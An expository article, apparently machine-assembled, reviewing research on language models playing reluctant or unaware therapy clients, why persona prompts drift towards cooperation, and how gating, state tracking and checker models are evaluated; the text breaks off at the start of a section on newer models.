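# Why prompts fail to keep a language model unaware or resistant in a long conversation

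## What an unaware or resistant character requires of a language model

A simulated client is a language model playing a patient or therapy client. Counselling students practise on simulated clients, and developers use them to test AI therapists. The designer usually writes a persona prompt, which tells the model before the conversation whom to play and how. Many of the characters worth playing do not want to talk or do not think that anything is wrong with them. Language models tend to play these characters badly. The character cooperates, explains itself and discloses things that a real client would hold back or would never have noticed. Researchers have offered several explanations, most of which suggest that a better prompt alone would probably not fix the problem.

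Suppose a counselling school wants its students to interview Martin, an invented delivery driver of 46 whose wife will leave him unless he sees someone about his drinking. The persona prompt describes him as a guarded man who denies having a drinking problem. A student asks why he has come, and Martin answers that his wife booked it and that he has a few beers like anybody else. When she asks how many, he says four or five, more on Fridays. She asks about his evenings, and he says the house has been quiet since his father died. She asks what he does when it is quiet, and he says he supposes he has a drink. When she asks him to say a little more, he tells her in his fifth reply that he has been using alcohol to avoid grieving, that his father drank the same way, and that he never learned how else to cope with being alone. Her questions were not especially clever, but Martin has volunteered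 the insight she was supposed to draw out of him.

### How a chat model plays a part

A chat model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each one from everything in its input. When the model plays Martin, the input is the persona prompt followed by the transcript so far. Software adds each new message to the transcript, then feeds the prompt and updated transcript back in for the next reply. *Can You Share Your Story?* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) sets this out in pseudocode for its client simulator, MindVoyager, where every client reply is a function of the client's profile and the dialogue up to that point.

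A turn is one message by one speaker, and an exchange is one message from each speaker. When the model writes Martin's fifth reply, its input contains the persona prompt and nine turns, four of them Martin's. The prompt has not changed since the first reply, but it now makes up a smaller share of the input. The model is also continuing a transcript in which Martin has already brought up his father's death and admitted to drinking when the house is quiet. If his fourth reply departs slightly from the persona, that reply is part of the input for the fifth.

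Developers first train a language model to predict text, using large amounts of it. In post-training, they then use example answers and ratings of the model's output to turn it into a helpful assistant. A helpful assistant answers questions clearly and in full, which doesn't suit Martin. *Beyond Compliance* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that simulated clients are over-compliant because designers build them on models that already lean towards compliance, and that changing the prompt makes them only superficially difficult.

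A designer who doesn't trust the prompt can control the rest of the input instead, through gating or state tracking. Gating means keeping a fact out of the model's input until a stated condition holds, such as the client trusting the therapist enough. State tracking means recording the client's trust, stage or mood outside the model's free text and using that record to direct each reply.

### Not saying and not knowing

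"Difficult" covers two quite different people. An unwilling client knows something and will not say it. An unaware client does not know it.

Liu and colleagues use a 1989 definition of resistance in counselling as behaviour that avoids or reduces the disclosure a counsellor asks for, because disclosing causes discomfort or anxiety. *PatientAct* (Sabour, NG and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of going silent, changing the subject and pushing back directly. An unaware client can behave in the same ways, so it is safer to use "resistance" for any behaviour that holds off the other speaker, whatever its cause.

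Kim and colleagues separate the two with a pair of traits. Openness is willingness to share personal information and to consider other views. Metacognition is awareness of one's own thoughts, feelings and patterns. The traits can come apart. One client chats happily for an hour and has no idea why he cannot sleep, while another knows precisely what is wrong and will not tell a stranger. (Some researchers score a narrower quality, receptivity, which is how readily a client accepts what a counsellor says, from 1 for low to 5 for high.)

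The difference shows up among real drinkers. *Alcohol use disorder severity and reported reasons not to seek treatment* covers 1,008 primary care patients with a diagnosed alcohol use disorder in six European countries. Of these, 810 had received no treatment, and 251 of the untreated patients gave a reason for not seeking it. The most common reasons were lack of problem awareness (55.3%) and stigma or shame (28.6%). Someone who sees no problem has no reason to hide one, as an ashamed person does. Most of the untreated patients gave no reason, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that a simulator offering only secretive drinkers would miss a large group.

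Psychiatrists describe patients who are unaware of their illness as having low insight. Rose and Harvey (2024), in *Anosognosia in schizophrenia*, define clinical insight as being aware that one may have a mental illness, acknowledging the reality of one's experiences, and accepting the need for treatment. They cite estimates that 50% to 98% of people with schizophrenia do not know they have a mental illness. "Anosognosia", the older neurological word for unawareness of a deficit, now covers a range of neurological and psychiatric conditions.

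Low insight can involve a weak response to contrary evidence as well as a missing fact. Rose and Harvey describe an experiment in which participants sorted 64 cards. After each sort, participants judged whether they were correct, rated their confidence, and then heard whether they had been right. Confidence followed the feedback among participants with bipolar disorder but did not change among those with schizophrenia. An actor playing such a person has to hear good contrary evidence and carry on much as before. This is awkward for a chat model because it computes each reply from an input that includes everything the counsellor has said.

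Martin's case is milder and far more common. Addiction counsellors would probably place him in precontemplation, the earliest of five stages of change. People in this stage do not intend to change in the foreseeable future, and the University of Rhode Island's *Stages of Change* describes many of them as "unaware or underaware" of their problems. The US government's treatment guide, SAMHSA's *From Precontemplation to Contemplation* (2019), includes both clients who do not recognise a problem and clients who recognise it but are not ready to act. Telling a model to play "a client in precontemplation" therefore does not specify whether the client is unaware of his problem or unwilling to change.

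Morris, Richards and Albery (2025), in *Problem Recognition as A Discrete Concept for Change Processes*, criticise the stages for long-standing conceptual and measurement problems, and point to a lack of support for the idea that motivational treatments work by raising a client's readiness. Precontemplation is still a useful description of how people talk, and Morris and colleagues refine it by separating recognising a problem from noticing its consequences. A drinker may list the consequences freely but think them minor, or worth it, or nothing like what happens to real problem drinkers. In one general population survey they cite, 25.4% of people with probable alcohol dependence judged their own drinking to be average or below. Morris and colleagues advise against the word "denial" as simplistic and stigmatising. Their account suggests that a convincing Martin would talk openly about the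 five beers and the row with his wife, but count neither as a sign of a problem.

### Why unawareness is the odder demand

A designer can make Martin unwilling by writing down a secret and adding an instruction to keep it. Anyone can then search the transcript to see whether he kept it. To make Martin unaware, the designer has to describe a belief that he cannot report.

Rose and Harvey quote a letter in which Seneca tells of a woman who had suddenly gone blind and did not know it. An actor playing her must know that she is blind in order to stumble in the right places, but can never have her say so, or say anything that would only make sense if she knew. The designer of an unaware client faces the same dilemma. If the prompt omits the client's problem, the model has nothing to keep the signs of it consistent and will improvise, a complaint Sabour and colleagues make about early simulators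 with thin profiles. If the prompt includes the problem, it is in the input for every reply, usually in a clinician's tidy words.

The base client prompt that Kim and colleagues print has slots for the client's core beliefs, intermediate beliefs and coping strategies. Their sample entries include "I am out of control" as a core belief and keeping a distance from family to avoid conflict as a coping strategy. The designers ask the model to convey such things implicitly, but the core belief is already written as a first-person sentence that a client might reach after months of therapy, and the model only has to repeat it.

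### Who needs difficult clients

Sabour and colleagues name three uses for simulated clients, and a cooperative client undermines each one. Trainee counsellors never meet realistic resistance, which is a serious gap if Liu and colleagues are right that virtually all clients show some resistance and that the counsellor's handling of it shapes the outcome. AI therapists get inflated scores, because a client who announces his core beliefs leaves them nothing to discover. Synthetic conversations, which researchers generate as data for training and study, lack the friction of real therapy. Real transcripts do little to supply it, since Liu and colleagues observe that resistance rarely appears in open datasets, partly because curation for ethics and privacy removes it.

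A difficult character can reveal weaknesses in the AI that talks to it. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) had AI educators explain hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients, then questioned the patients and scored their answers from 0 to 1. As an educator, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.80 with neutral patients and 0.53 with distrustful ones. All eight educators did worst with the distrustful patients. If those patients had become agreeable during the conversation, much of that gap might have disappeared, and the educators would have looked better than they were.

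### A prompt that forbids drift

The DischargeBench patient prompt is a good example of current practice because it includes explicit rules against drifting out of character. It gives Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which plays the patient, a medical history, an education level, a degree of health literacy and one of five personalities, which the model must embody in every response. The patient must not volunteer anything the educator hasn't asked about. Rule 6 reads, "Do NOT suddenly become cooperative, calm, or clear if your personality says otherwise." It also bans "personality drift" and requires consistency from the first message to the last.

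One of the five personalities, the "minimizer", resembles Martin. He calls serious symptoms minor, says "a little soreness" where "sharp pain" would be accurate, and dismisses concern with cheerful reassurance. In their prompt, Jang and colleagues describe how he behaves but not whether he believes what he says, so he could be either an unwilling patient or an unaware one. This may well be good enough for teaching somebody about their tablets, but not for therapy, where the counsellor's next move depends on which he is.

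The designers also had a second language model check every turn, rather than relying on rule 6. When the patient slips, the checker adds a correction to the patient's prompt for the next reply, or discards a badly broken turn and has the patient try again. If the retries fail, it stops the session. It stopped 6.3% of the 12,800 sessions because the patient had broken persona. If the few sessions that ran to the 100-turn limit are also counted, the failure rate is 16.9% with distrustful patients, 2.5% with minimizers and 2.2% with neutral patients. Jang and colleagues do not report how many of the broken patients had turned cooperative, so these rates do not measure drift towards openness. Two emergency physicians who talked with 48 of the patients mostly found them convincing, and disagreed with the portrayal of personality in only 8% of ratings. A detailed prompt can evidently keep a model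 in a difficult character in most sessions, at least when a second model checks and corrects it.

### The claim that prompting is not enough

Kim and colleagues are more pessimistic, concluding that "prompt engineering alone is insufficient for simulation of challenging clients", meaning clients with low openness and low metacognition. They explain that developers optimise language models for fluent, coherent text, which can make cooperative replies the default. The models also tend to fill gaps with more detail than a reluctant, unaware client would give, and they may "inadvertently shift to cooperative, high-disclosure styles once the conversation becomes complex."

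The default towards cooperation and the surplus of detail would spoil even a client's first reply. The shift would develop over time, but Kim and colleagues assert it without measuring it. They support their wider conclusion with an expert review of simulated sessions and a small test of prompts on GPT-4o-mini, neither of which follows a client turn by turn. They also do not say what makes a conversation complex. It could be length, emotional weight or the number of topics, and each would call for a different experiment.

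The conclusion is only that prompting alone is not enough. MindVoyager still uses a persona prompt, but adds a form of gating. Other groups that doubt plain prompting give different reasons. Liu and colleagues blame the compliance of the underlying model, so they retrain it. Sabour and colleagues blame profiles that do not explain how a client's problems arose, and designs that make everything about the client equally available from the start. These diagnoses are compatible, but a remedy for one may not address the others.

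### Three ways to end up with an open client

Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating every forthcoming client as the same failure. A client can be too open from the start, showing none of the assigned reluctance or unawareness. This is not drift, which is when the character's behaviour changes over a conversation in a way the persona prompt does not call for. A client can also open up because the therapist has earned it, as happens in good therapy. SAMHSA notes that defensiveness and reluctance to change fall as clients become more engaged in counselling.

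A client may open up because the therapist has earned it, so a rise in openness proves little by itself. The prompt may also call for it. Kim and colleagues' base client prompt tells the client to reveal deeper concerns gradually as the session progresses, so a client who does this is following instructions, even if the therapist is mediocre.

Testing a simulated client with different therapists can show whether its openness is earned or the result of drift. Sabour and colleagues draw on an annotation study of 212 real counselling sessions, which found that trust usually grows in small steps and occasionally drops by a larger one. A simulated client that steadily opens up to a dismissive counsellor is probably drifting. Constant resistance can also be a flaw. Sabour and colleagues fault an earlier simulator because its "resistant" clients resist an empathic therapist as much as a dismissive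 one.

Drift is the most likely explanation for Martin's later openness, because his first reply was guarded, his prompt contained nothing about opening up, and the student had done little to win him over. The school could check by running the same prompt with a student who interrupts him and lectures him about his liver. If Martin still mentions his father's drinking by the fifth reply, the first student had not earned that disclosure.

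## What clinicians notice in simulated clients

By 2023, clinicians were complaining that simulated clients were too cooperative. In *LLM-empowered Chatbots for Psychiatrist and Patient Simulation*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) worked with seven psychiatrists to make ChatGPT play a depressed outpatient. The psychiatrists found it hard to say in advance what would make a chatbot resemble a patient, because they had never talked to an unrealistic one. The researchers therefore built a plain version for them to criticize.

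### Three attempts at a depressed patient

The first prompt told ChatGPT to play a patient talking to a doctor, gave it a list of symptoms, and allowed it to mention only one symptom per exchange. The simulated patient mostly reported its symptoms accurately, but the psychiatrists thought it too calm and polite. It described itself in language close to that of DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual. It also readily acknowledged its symptoms and described them in detail, while real patients may go silent or play down their symptoms to avoid being a burden.

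The simulated client was too open from the start. Its clinical language may have come partly from the prompt, because ChatGPT drafted the symptom list and a psychiatrist revised it.

For the second version, Chen and colleagues kept the original prompt and added three instructions. The patient should describe symptoms vaguely and colloquially, relating them to daily life; its emotions could fluctuate; and it should resist doctors and be slow to reveal some of its feelings. The patient now spoke more naturally and sometimes expressed reluctance to seek help, but the added instructions had a clear effect only in the first few exchanges. The researchers concluded that the chatbot tended to forget the instructions given at the beginning.

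To address this, Chen and colleagues had the software add a short reminder to the end of the psychiatrist's latest message before each reply, without the psychiatrist seeing it. The reminder listed colloquial language, life experience and low mood or mood swings, and told the patient to "refuse or answer briefly due to resistance". The software removed it afterwards so that reminders did not accumulate in the transcript. They put it at the end because they believed that the last part of the input influences ChatGPT most. They report that, with the reminders, the patient stayed colloquial and could still resist late in the conversation.

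Drift is a better explanation than skilled interviewing for why the resistant version of the patient opened up. The psychiatrists did have to guide and encourage this version more, so they may have earned some of its later openness. But its colloquial speech also faded, and good interviewing should not make a patient start using the language of a diagnostic manual. The researchers give only their general impression of when the drift began.

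Eleven other psychiatrists then talked to the original patient and the final one, and rated both from 1 to 4. The average rating for realism rose from 1.93 to 2.21, and the average for mental state, which included reluctance to communicate, rose from 2.07 to 2.42. These gains were modest, and the final patient was still not convincing. The share of symptoms left unmentioned, which the researchers used as a measure of resistance, rose only from 9.1% to 12.3%. The final patient also reported more symptoms that were not on its list (18.4%, up from 15.1%), possibly because the added instructions about style and resistance made the model follow the list less closely. Since the final version had both the new instructions and the reminders, it is unclear from the ratings how much the reminders contributed.

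### Clients who understand themselves too well

Chen's psychiatrists complained mainly about manner and cooperation. Two years later, three specialists in psychological counselling advised Kim and colleagues. They reviewed twenty sessions in which GPT-4o-mini played both the client and the therapist, and described how the client differed from real ones. They complained most often about the client's self-awareness (36.11% of their feedback), followed by its openness to sharing experiences (26.39%), openness to suggestions (19.44%), and rapid emotional change (11.11%).

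These are shares of the comments, not of the clients. They are consistent with a total of 72 comments, 26 of them about self-awareness. Self-awareness is the largest single category, but the two kinds of openness together make up more of the feedback, at almost 46%.

Self-awareness stood out because, according to the experts, the simulated client recognised its feelings and behaviour patterns and explained them clearly. Real clients often don't know what to answer. They may be confused, never have thought about the question, or not know where to begin. Even those who know themselves well have trouble describing their feelings and behaviour in detail.

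A real client can be willing to talk, so openness alone gives a counsellor no particular reason for suspicion. Clients who can explain in a few tidy sentences how their feelings, habits and past are connected are much rarer. A counsellor might think Martin, the delivery driver, an easy client if he talked freely about his drinking from the first minute, but she would suspect that someone had coached him if he explained that he drinks to avoid grieving.

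Of the four categories, only rapid emotional change necessarily concerns change within a session, such as a client who arrives in despair and is hopeful a few replies later. It drew the fewest comments, but this doesn't show that drift is rare, because a client who is fully open in his first reply has little room to become more so. A model also played the therapist, so some of the comments may reflect the therapist's odd behavior. For example, a therapist who keeps offering interpretations gives a compliant client plenty to agree with.

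### A patient who sounded like a therapist

In *Patient-Ψ*, Wang, Milani and colleagues (2024) tried to make GPT-4 a more realistic patient by giving it a more detailed person to play. Two clinical psychologists wrote descriptions of 106 patients, drawing on summaries of therapy transcripts. Each description contains the patient's history, core and intermediate beliefs, and coping strategies, along with a situation and the thoughts, emotions and behaviour it triggers. The user also chooses one of six conversational styles: plain, upset, verbose, reserved, tangential or pleasing. The style stays fixed for the session. Sabour and colleagues faulted this simulator for resisting every therapist alike.

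Twenty practitioners and thirteen social work students each held two sessions with Patient-Ψ and two with a baseline, which was GPT-4 prompted with only a general description of a depressed or anxious patient. The practitioners found the baseline too forthcoming, and one said it felt "almost like doing therapy with a therapist."

The practitioners compared Patient-Ψ with the GPT-4 baseline on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour Patient-Ψ. It scored 1.3 for conversational style, 1.1 for emotional states and 0.6 for unhealthy patterns of thinking. The gain was smallest for patterns of thinking, so GPT-4 apparently had a fair idea of what depressed and anxious people believe. Wang and colleagues conclude that it conveyed this knowledge as a therapist would, directly and explicitly. However, the practitioners were used to traditional training, such as textbook examples and role-play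 with fellow students, and they rated even the baseline as more realistic than that.

The six styles mostly change how a patient talks. A reserved patient says little and an upset one shows frustration and resistance, but neither has to be unaware of anything. Trainees use the conversation to work out the patient's beliefs, then compare their answer with the description the psychologists wrote. The practitioners rated 97% of the patients as at least moderately accurate reflections of those descriptions. That accuracy is good for teaching, but it requires the beliefs to show in the conversation. If Martin gave no hint of his grief, he would probably be rated inaccurate, even if he were lifelike.

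One practitioner wanted the simulated patients to use more emotion words, so that their feelings would be clearer in text. Another, who worked with people from prisons, said those clients tend not to use feeling words at all.

The trainees in Wang and colleagues' study liked Patient-Ψ too, and thought it would improve their skills and confidence. But they were still in training or had seen fewer than five real patients, so they were better judges of whether practice felt useful than of whether a client was realistic. Inexperienced users can still sense that something is missing. *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different* (2026), a study of simulated patients designed with medical learners, notes that earlier evaluations repeatedly found the dialogue fluent but the relationship unlike one with a real patient, often because the simulated patient showed too little emotional response.

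### Awareness as something to track

For *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025), Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore interviewed six professional counsellors and five students before building a simulated drinker called SimPatient. The interviews therefore record what people wanted rather than complaints about a finished system. One professional asked for events between sessions, such as the patient going on a bender with friends, to throw the counsellor a "curve ball". Most interviewees supported the plan to model the patient's sense of control, confidence in resisting alcohol, response to its rewards, and awareness.

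Awareness here means insight into one's thoughts, feelings and behaviour around alcohol, including recognising harmful patterns. Martin lacks something very close to this. After every message from the counsellor, a separate GPT-4o agent rescores each quality from 1 to 10 and gives its reasons. The trainee can see a graph of the scores after the session. One professional thought this would help trainees learn the signs that a client is becoming more self-aware.

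This is state tracking, and it treats rising awareness as a possible result of good counselling rather than as a fault. It works only if the scores are right and the patient's words reflect them. Two of the researchers rated twenty examples of the scoring agent's work at an average of 4.63 out of 5, but they were checking their own system. In the later evaluation, professional and student counsellors found SimPatient highly usable and satisfying, though they could be satisfied with a patient who gains insight faster than a real drinker would. Steenstra and colleagues warn that language models tend to be agreeable, which makes resistant or deceptive patients difficult to simulate.

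### Scoring insight and disclosure

In more recent studies, clinicians rate these qualities. Sabour and colleagues had people with backgrounds in psychology score conversations from 1 to 5 without knowing which simulator had produced them. The raters gave separate scores for disclosure pacing (whether the client shares information at a natural pace) and resistance quality (whether the pushback feels authentic). Three people rated each conversation, and their agreement on these items was only moderate, at 0.41 to 0.43 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

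*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful rating form here. One item covers whether the patient discloses at a believable pace and whether his uncertainty, memory, self-awareness and insight are plausible. The rater can also flag "unrealistic oversharing or excessive self/clinical insight". Two psychology experts used the form after interviewing simulated patients in Persian, for up to 16 exchanges each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra played thirty psychiatric cases in two versions, one prompted with the raw case notes and an instruction to play the patient, the other with a detailed profile. Each expert interviewed one version of every case without knowing which.

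The experts flagged oversharing or excessive insight in 11 of the 30 raw-case interviews and 3 of the 30 profile-based ones. With profiles, flags for artificial or clinician-like speech also fell from 12 to 2, and average authenticity rose from 3.47 to 4.50 out of 5. So even a recent model often said too much when it had only the notes and a brief instruction, though not in most interviews.

The profile is a prompt, so the result counts against the view that prompting can do little. It combines a life story and personality with a list of facts, each marked with when the patient may mention it: freely, when the topic comes up, only if asked directly, or not at first. Across the 212 profiles that passed the researchers' checks, the patient may volunteer only 404 of 2,480 facts. The rest are still in the model's input from the beginning, so this is not gating. The profiles did not appear to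 make patients harder to diagnose, as the experts' first diagnosis matched the intended one in 29 profile-based interviews and 24 raw-case interviews.

This does not refute Kim and colleagues, whose conclusion was about resistant or unaware clients, because most of these patients had no instruction to be either. Mohammadi and colleagues also have not validated the form, and only one expert rated each interview, so nobody can check whether another would have agreed. The form's item and flag both combine disclosure with insight, so a patient who confesses a secret too soon would receive the same mark as one who understands his illness too well.

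Other researchers compare simulated patients with standardised patients, people trained to play a case for medical students. *Human or LLM as Standardized Patients?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that decides what to disclose separately from writing the reply. On eight expert-defined criteria, it came closer to human performers than earlier simulators did, particularly in controlled disclosure. The result is encouraging, but a performer also works from a script and knows the diagnosis, so matching one is an easier test than matching a person who doesn't know he is ill.

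The old complaint about calmness may be out of date. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with human standardised patients and found that the models tended to express more negative emotion than the humans did. It used computed measures of the text rather than clinicians' opinions, so its findings are not directly comparable with those of Chen's psychiatrists.

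### One score for a whole session

Clinicians are well placed to recognise a client who doesn't behave like a real one, and groups working with different models and in different countries have made much the same complaints. But a single score for a whole session doesn't show when the problem began. Suppose one simulated Martin is guarded for four replies and then explains his grief, while another explains it in his first sentence. Both could get the same flag for excessive insight, but only the first has drifted. Clinicians would have to score each reply to tell them apart. Chen and colleagues' remark about the first few exchanges is the closest thing here to a reply-by-reply record, but it includes no numbers.

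A clinician also cannot tell from a transcript what caused a simulated client's behaviour. Martin's sudden insight could come from a belief stated in his prompt, from the model's training, or from a counsellor who suggested the answer. Comparing two simulators can isolate the cause only if they differ in one respect. Patient-Ψ differed from its baseline in both the patient's description and the conversational style, and Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the controls in their profiles.

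Scoring every reply would take a lot of clinicians' time, so researchers often use a model judge instead. Wang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. Both models rated the over-forthcoming baseline as more faithful to real patients than Patient-Ψ, while practitioners had rated Patient-Ψ as more faithful. Sabour and colleagues found only weak correlations, from 0.09 to 0.29, between a GPT-5.4 judge and their human raters on coherence, disclosure pacing and resistance. GPT-4 was much better at identifying which beliefs a patient had expressed, so a model may be able to score how much a client reveals even if it cannot judge whether a real client would reveal that much.

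## Experiments that prompt for low openness and low awareness

In a prompt experiment, researchers keep the model the same, change its instructions, and measure whether the client behaves differently. If a client told to be guarded talks almost as freely as one told nothing, the instruction has little effect. Most of the clinicians' comparisons could not isolate the instruction's effect this way.

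### Asking for a client low in both traits

Kim and colleagues ran the only experiment here that explicitly prompts for low awareness. They gave GPT-4o-mini three client prompts in different styles, then had the same model score the clients' openness and metacognition from 1 to 5. Clients told to behave realistically averaged 5.0 on both traits. Clients told to be low in both still averaged 4.28 for openness and 4.15 for metacognition.

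The instruction had some effect, possibly more than the scores show. An average of 5.0 means every "realistic" client got the top score, so the judge could not record that one was more open than another. Still, a client who scores above 4 for awareness after being told to have little would be no use for playing Martin.

The numbers are also weak evidence. GPT-4o-mini is a small model, and it scored its own outputs. Kim and colleagues don't report how many sessions they ran, how much the scores varied, or whether clinicians checked them. It is hard to guess which way a model judge would err, because it might overrate its own weak attempts at reserve or take any fluent sentence about feelings as a sign of self-awareness.

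The wording of the prompt could matter a lot. The base client prompt that Kim and colleagues published has a slot for the level of each trait. It describes a client with low openness as giving short, vague or avoidant answers until the therapist has built some rapport. It doesn't describe how a client with low metacognition talks, so the model has to work out how a person with little self-awareness would answer. A designer could instead write that Martin thinks he drinks like everybody else and finds an ordinary explanation whenever someone points out a pattern. Kim and colleagues' test doesn't show how well such a prompt would work.

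### Four prompts and a stage tracker

*Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on receptivity. Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling, often used with drinkers and smokers, that draws out the client's own reasons for changing. The researchers took 86 sessions from AnnoMI, a public collection of transcribed demonstration videos. GPT-4 wrote a profile of each client, covering their background, the beliefs that stop them changing, a reason that might persuade them, the plans they would accept, and their receptivity from 1 to 5.

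GPT-3.5-turbo then played each client three times under each of five methods, for 258 sessions per method. The same model also played the counsellor and a moderator, who ended the session when the client agreed to a plan, the counsellor gave up, or the conversation reached 100 turns.

Four of the methods used only a prompt. The simplest prompt contained little besides the client's problem, such as drinking. Another contained the transcript of the original session and an instruction to play the same client with a different therapist. A third contained the profile. The fullest prompt combined the profile with a list of eleven things a client might do, including denying the problem, blaming others, hesitating and accepting a plan.

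The fifth method used state tracking, and went through four steps for each reply:

1. **Stage.** A model compares the counsellor's words with the profile to decide which stage of change the client has reached. A client in precontemplation moves on only when the counsellor mentions his particular reason for changing. In contemplation he admits the problem but wavers, and he moves on once the counsellor has dealt with the beliefs that hold him back. He then discusses plans, and the session closes after they have covered one he would accept.
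2. **Action.** The software picks what the client will do from a short list for that stage. In precontemplation he can deny, downplay, blame, give information or make polite conversation.
3. **Information.** If the action calls for a fact or belief, a model picks one item from the profile.
4. **Reply.** The model writes the client's words, following an instruction that states the stage, the action and any chosen item.

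The second step uses two sets of probabilities. A model reads the conversation and estimates how likely each action is. The researchers also counted how often AnnoMI clients at that stage and level of receptivity took each action. The software averages the two and draws an action at random:

P(action) = ½ × P(action, given the conversation) + ½ × P(action, given stage and receptivity)

Suppose the student asks Martin whether his drinking has hurt his marriage. Based on the conversation, the model might estimate a 20% chance that he downplays the problem. If the most resistant clients in the transcripts downplayed things 40% of the time, the software would use the average, 30%. (These figures are invented.) Martin can't acknowledge that he needs to change, because that action isn't on the list for precontemplation. So the model doesn't decide whether he gives in, and only has to word his denial.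 This is not gating, because the whole profile stays in the model's input.

The table compares the five methods with the original sessions. "Motivated" means roughly that the client has accepted a reason to change.

| Client | Average receptivity (1–5) | Motivated by turn 20 | Average turn when motivated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: problem only | 4.42 | 100% | 6.6 |
| Prompt: original transcript | 4.08 | 100% | 7.6 |
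| Prompt: profile | 4.12 | 96% | 9.8 |
| Prompt: profile and list of actions | 3.86 | 94% | 9.9 |
| Stage tracking | 3.32 | 69% | 18.6 |
| Original sessions | 3.27 | 48% | 27.6 |

More detailed prompts slowed the client by only about three turns. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other models and got similar results. On GPT-4o, the strongest of them, 85% to 100% of the prompt-only clients had become motivated by turn 20, compared with 61% of those with tracking.

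They also assigned receptivity directly. They gave each of four clients a receptivity of 1, 3 and 5 in turn, and two experts rated each session as low (1), middle (3) or high (5). The fullest prompt had no visible control over receptivity. Its average ratings were 5.0, 4.3 and 5.0 for assigned levels of 1, 3 and 5, so both experts rated all four clients "high" even when the assigned level was 1. With stage tracking, the averages were 1.3, 3.0 and 4.3.

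### What the tracking result can support

The original sessions are acted demonstrations from YouTube, which makes them a weak standard for comparison. We can't use the 48% to estimate how many real clients give in within twenty turns. An actor in a teaching video may well give in sooner than a real drinker, so that viewers can see the technique work. If so, the prompt-only clients are even less realistic than the table suggests.

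The tracker's design also accounts for some of its success. The researchers took its action frequencies from the same transcripts they compared it with, and a strict rule stops a client from becoming motivated until the counsellor finds the right reason. Many tracked sessions ended because the counsellor gave up on a client who was still in precontemplation. Yang and colleagues suspect that this rule also explains why their most receptive clients scored only 4.3, since even a willing client has to wait for the counsellor to find his reason.

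The experts who rated the sessions were co-authors, and four clients is a very small sample. In a separate rating of six clients, the experts gave the two best prompts 2.38 and 2.50 out of 5 for realism, stage tracking 3.16, and the actors 4.72. They complained mainly that the prompt-only clients gave in too easily. But when Sabour and colleagues retested stage tracking on GPT-4o in 2026, their raters found it the least realistic of four simulators.

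I would not treat the prompts as a fair test of what prompting can do.

The sample profile gives receptivity only as a number, "Receptivity: 3", although Yang and colleagues had written a description of each level for scoring the sessions. The fullest prompt tells the client to follow his persona strictly, but also that he can "change your state and attitude flexibly". The prompt therefore allows him to change his mind, so it isn't drift when he does. The profile also states the reason that would persuade him. The experiment shows convincingly that a number in a profile doesn't make a client resistant, but a prompt that describes resistant behaviour in detail might work better.

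### Prompts that produce difficult patients

In *Beyond the Script*, Bodonhelyi, Stegemann-Philipps and colleagues (2025) wrote much more detailed GPT-4 prompts for two patients based on the family therapist Virginia Satir's account of how people communicate under stress. The "accuser" is a bus driver with chronic pain who is angry that nobody has helped him. The "rationalizer" is a manager with moderate depression and burnout who thinks he is short of vitamin B12.

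Of the clients in these experiments, the manager comes closest to being unaware. He freely reports his tiredness and poor sleep but explains them wrongly, and he is sceptical of psychological explanations. Giving him a mistaken belief avoids the problem of describing a belief he cannot report, because he can state the mistaken one openly. A prompt for Martin could likewise have him blame his wife for making a fuss.

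Each patient's description has 45 categories, including his mood, the topics he avoids and how he reacts to unwelcome questions. His opening message also contains private thoughts that the user can't see. In early versions the patients kept their style for only four to six of the user's messages before fading towards a neutral tone. Bodonhelyi and colleagues report that more detail about mood and situation fixed this. The software also reinserts the description near the end of the input as the chat grows, so the result doesn't come from an opening prompt alone.

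The early patients also had the opposite fault. They refused therapy so rigidly that expert testers couldn't persuade them, even after ten interactions and long explanations, which shows that a chat model doesn't always give in. The researchers made the patients less rigid by adding conditions and sample answers. A patient would then consider therapy, but only after the user had acknowledged his feelings and explained how stress might be connected to his symptoms.

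At a psychosomatic medicine conference, 14 attendees then tried the accuser and 15 tried the rationalizer. They rated the authenticity of the two styles at 3.8 and 3.7 out of 5. However, when they chose adjectives for the rationalizer, they picked words from the accuser's style as often as words from his own (41.5% each). No group tried a patient with a plainer prompt, so it is unclear how much the detail helped.

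The model may not have reliably followed the prompt's conditions for accepting therapy either. Seven people suggested psychotherapy to the rationalizer, and Bodonhelyi and colleagues report that he accepted, but only five had addressed his feelings and assessed his symptoms, as the prompt required. If he accepted all seven suggestions, at least two came from people who had not met the conditions.

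*PatientSim* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of characters, all patients in an emergency department. Its prompts combine a medical profile with one of six personalities, including impatient and distrustful, and specify how well the patient speaks the language, how much of their medical history they remember and how confused they are. Eight models played the patients, and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored how well each one kept to its assigned personality. The averages ranged from 3.23 to 3.94 out of 4. Four clinicians then held 108 conversations with patients played by Llama 3.3 70B and gave them an average of 3.89 out of 4 across six criteria.

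A prompt can give a patient a recognisable personality, but Kyung and colleagues found that most models struggled with impatience and distrust, and suggest that safety training may be the reason. The judges read a description of the persona before rating it, which made a match easier to see. A distrustful patient in an emergency department still wants treatment, so he can sound hostile while answering every question. The personality score measures whether he seems distrustful, not how much he discloses.

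Kyung and colleagues did not vary insight. Their closest condition is a patient who remembers his medical history poorly, although the prompt contains all of it. The models scored 3.31 to 3.78 out of 4 for matching the assigned level of recall, so they can apparently act as if they don't know some of what is in their input. But a model can play a patient who forgets the name of a tablet just by leaving it out, whereas Martin remembers the beers and has to misjudge what they mean. Confusion also differs from a lack of insight, since a confused or cognitively impaired patient may still know that he is ill.

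### Newer models

Liu and colleagues tested more capable models in 2026, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Their prompts described several kinds of resistant and cooperative reaction. The model played 100 clients, three times each, replying to counsellor lines taken from existing conversations. The researchers then checked whether the simulated client resisted at the same points as the client in the reference conversation.

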